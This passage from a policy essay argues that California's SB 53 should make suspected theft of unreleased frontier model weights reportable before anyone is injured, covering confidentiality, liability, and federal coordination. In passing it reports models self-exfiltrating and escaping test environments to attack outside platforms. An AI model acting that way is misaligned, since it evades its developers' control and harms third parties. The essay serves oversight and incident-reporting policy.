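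California so far seems to be getting too few reports. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Since no frontier developer has publicly confirmed a theft of its weights in the past two years, a rule about theft would probably produce few reports. Cal OES would still have to sort them, and Ziosi and colleagues count the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The first sorting of theft reports could be fairly simple. Cal OES could start with confirmed copies of models better than any that are free to download, and leave intrusions in which probably nothing was copied until later.

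Defining a reportable incident is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, notes that the term still has no settled definition four years after Congress passed CIRCIA. Lawmakers could avoid much of this difficulty by naming the exfiltration of unreleased weights as a reportable incident, as the EU's Code does, but they would still have to decide how much suspicion of theft should trigger a report.

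If a state office kept detailed accounts of how thieves had broken into AI companies, other thieves would want to read them. Arnold and Llerena propose that when a full report would get in the way of a company's response, the company send a simple notice first and the details once the incident is over or officials ask for them. This also improves secrecy, because a notice that someone has copied a certain model is of little use to a hacker, while a description of the method could help one until every company has fixed the same flaw. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers can already submit SB 53 reports confidentially through a Cal OES portal.

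Arnold and Llerena want officials to protect the information and also to share it widely, but these aims conflict because every new recipient could leak it. Officials could reduce the risk by giving each recipient only what it needs. A hospital needs to know what the stolen model can do but not whose it is, and another developer needs to know how the thief got in but not which model was stolen. But there are so few frontier developers that people would soon guess which one it was.

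Companies may avoid reporting a theft for fear of liability, since a report invites questions about their security. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, California's attorney general opened an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. A company that had said nothing about a similar incident would have avoided both. Requiring every developer to report would reduce the advantage of staying silent, at least among companies that obey the rule.

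Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that officials can gather information without punishing anyone for uncovering a problem. That might work for studying how often models misbehave, but it would work poorly for theft, because the police cannot investigate a theft from an unnamed victim and nobody can warn hospitals about an unnamed model's abilities. CIRCIA's approach is better because it limits how regulators can use the report itself against the company. The company could still face a penalty if other evidence showed that it had neglected its security.

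A company that has to report a theft only after discovering it has a reason not to look for one. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar worry about risk assessments, which a company may skip if it would have nothing to report without them. They propose a legal minimum, which for theft would be the rule on keeping logs.

The most damaging objection to California's choice of recipient is that the office receiving the reports cannot act on them, and Arnold and Llerena largely accept it. They write that if reports stay with a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but loses most of the benefit. They expect the federal government to take the lead in the gravest cases, because states often lack the resources and expertise to deal with national security. They propose sharing reports with whoever can use them, from the governor to federal officials and allied governments.

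SB 53 already lets Cal OES send incident reports to the federal government, but Cal OES has no report of a theft to send until the theft has injured someone. Under the text at Counsel Stack, Cal OES can also designate a federal rule in place of its own, even if that rule does not require companies to tell California. If CISA's rule took effect and Cal OES designated it, a company could report a theft to CISA alone. That might be good for the hospital, since CISA exists to warn likely targets, but California would then depend on CISA to tell it about the theft.

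Cal OES has at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who joined it after helping to write *Trust but Verify*, but its power to find out what a short first notice leaves out is more limited. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to be able to set reporting requirements by regulation and to investigate, because officials often do not know which details they need until after an incident. According to Mission Local, the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face hack agreed to OpenAI's terms, under which they would examine only 18 days and would not assess how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. A state investigator with legal powers would not have to accept such limits.

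The objections are good reasons to keep the first report short and private, and to send it to an office that can warn people. They do not justify waiting until someone is injured, because waiting would reduce the number of reports but would not ease the other problems.

### The attempts at change in 2026

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

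OpenAI's definition does not require that anyone be harmed, but it covers only a model's conduct against another company. It would therefore exclude a hacker or employee who stole OpenAI's weights. It would usually exclude self-exfiltration too, because the weights belong to the developer, unless the model broke into someone else's server to store the copy. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal security, which might prevent self-exfiltration but would not require anyone to report it. An outside company that has been hacked may well discover the attack and announce it, as Hugging Face did. A reporting duty would add the most when weights are stolen, because there is no such outside victim at first.

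OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and the state does not appear to have acted on it before the session ended. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety in September, reviving the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he vetoed in 2024. The order set up an expert group to recommend changes to the state's AI laws and consider how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models. It also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws about independent assessors. These assessors might find signs of a theft, but an executive order cannot change SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

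The group's advice led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state published on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends emergency shutdown powers and wider reporting of safety incidents. The Governor of California's announcement does not specify which incidents companies would newly have to report. It cites two reasons for acting: dozens of cases in which models escaped from test environments and attacked outside platforms, and the risk of AI that designs its own successors. Lawmakers who worked from that list could easily write a rule that covers escapes but not theft by people.

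Reactions to the recommendations were mostly positive. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, which published Arnold and Llerena's article, called them "excellent". AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI developers, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports both comments, along with Xavier Becerra's promise to move quickly on legislation when he takes office as governor in January.

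Congress could also act, although the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Mission Local. OpenAI hopes that states will adopt compatible rules that later become the national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to The Next Web. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and thinks it could come early in 2027, with the new Congress. If Congress did copy the states, it might copy the injury condition too, since California, New York and Illinois all have it. A change to California's definition could therefore matter outside the state.

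A fairly small amendment to SB 53 would make a theft reportable before anyone is hurt. California could drop the condition about death and injury for suspected exfiltration of unreleased weights, and keep it for unauthorized access that shows no sign of copying. It would also need to start the deadline when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, as New York and Illinois do, because proving that the weights were copied may take weeks. The 24-hour rule could keep its current wording. Because the theft itself would count as a critical safety incident, a company that learned of a planned attack on a hospital would have to warn the police within a day, even if the stolen copy had not yet hurt anyone.
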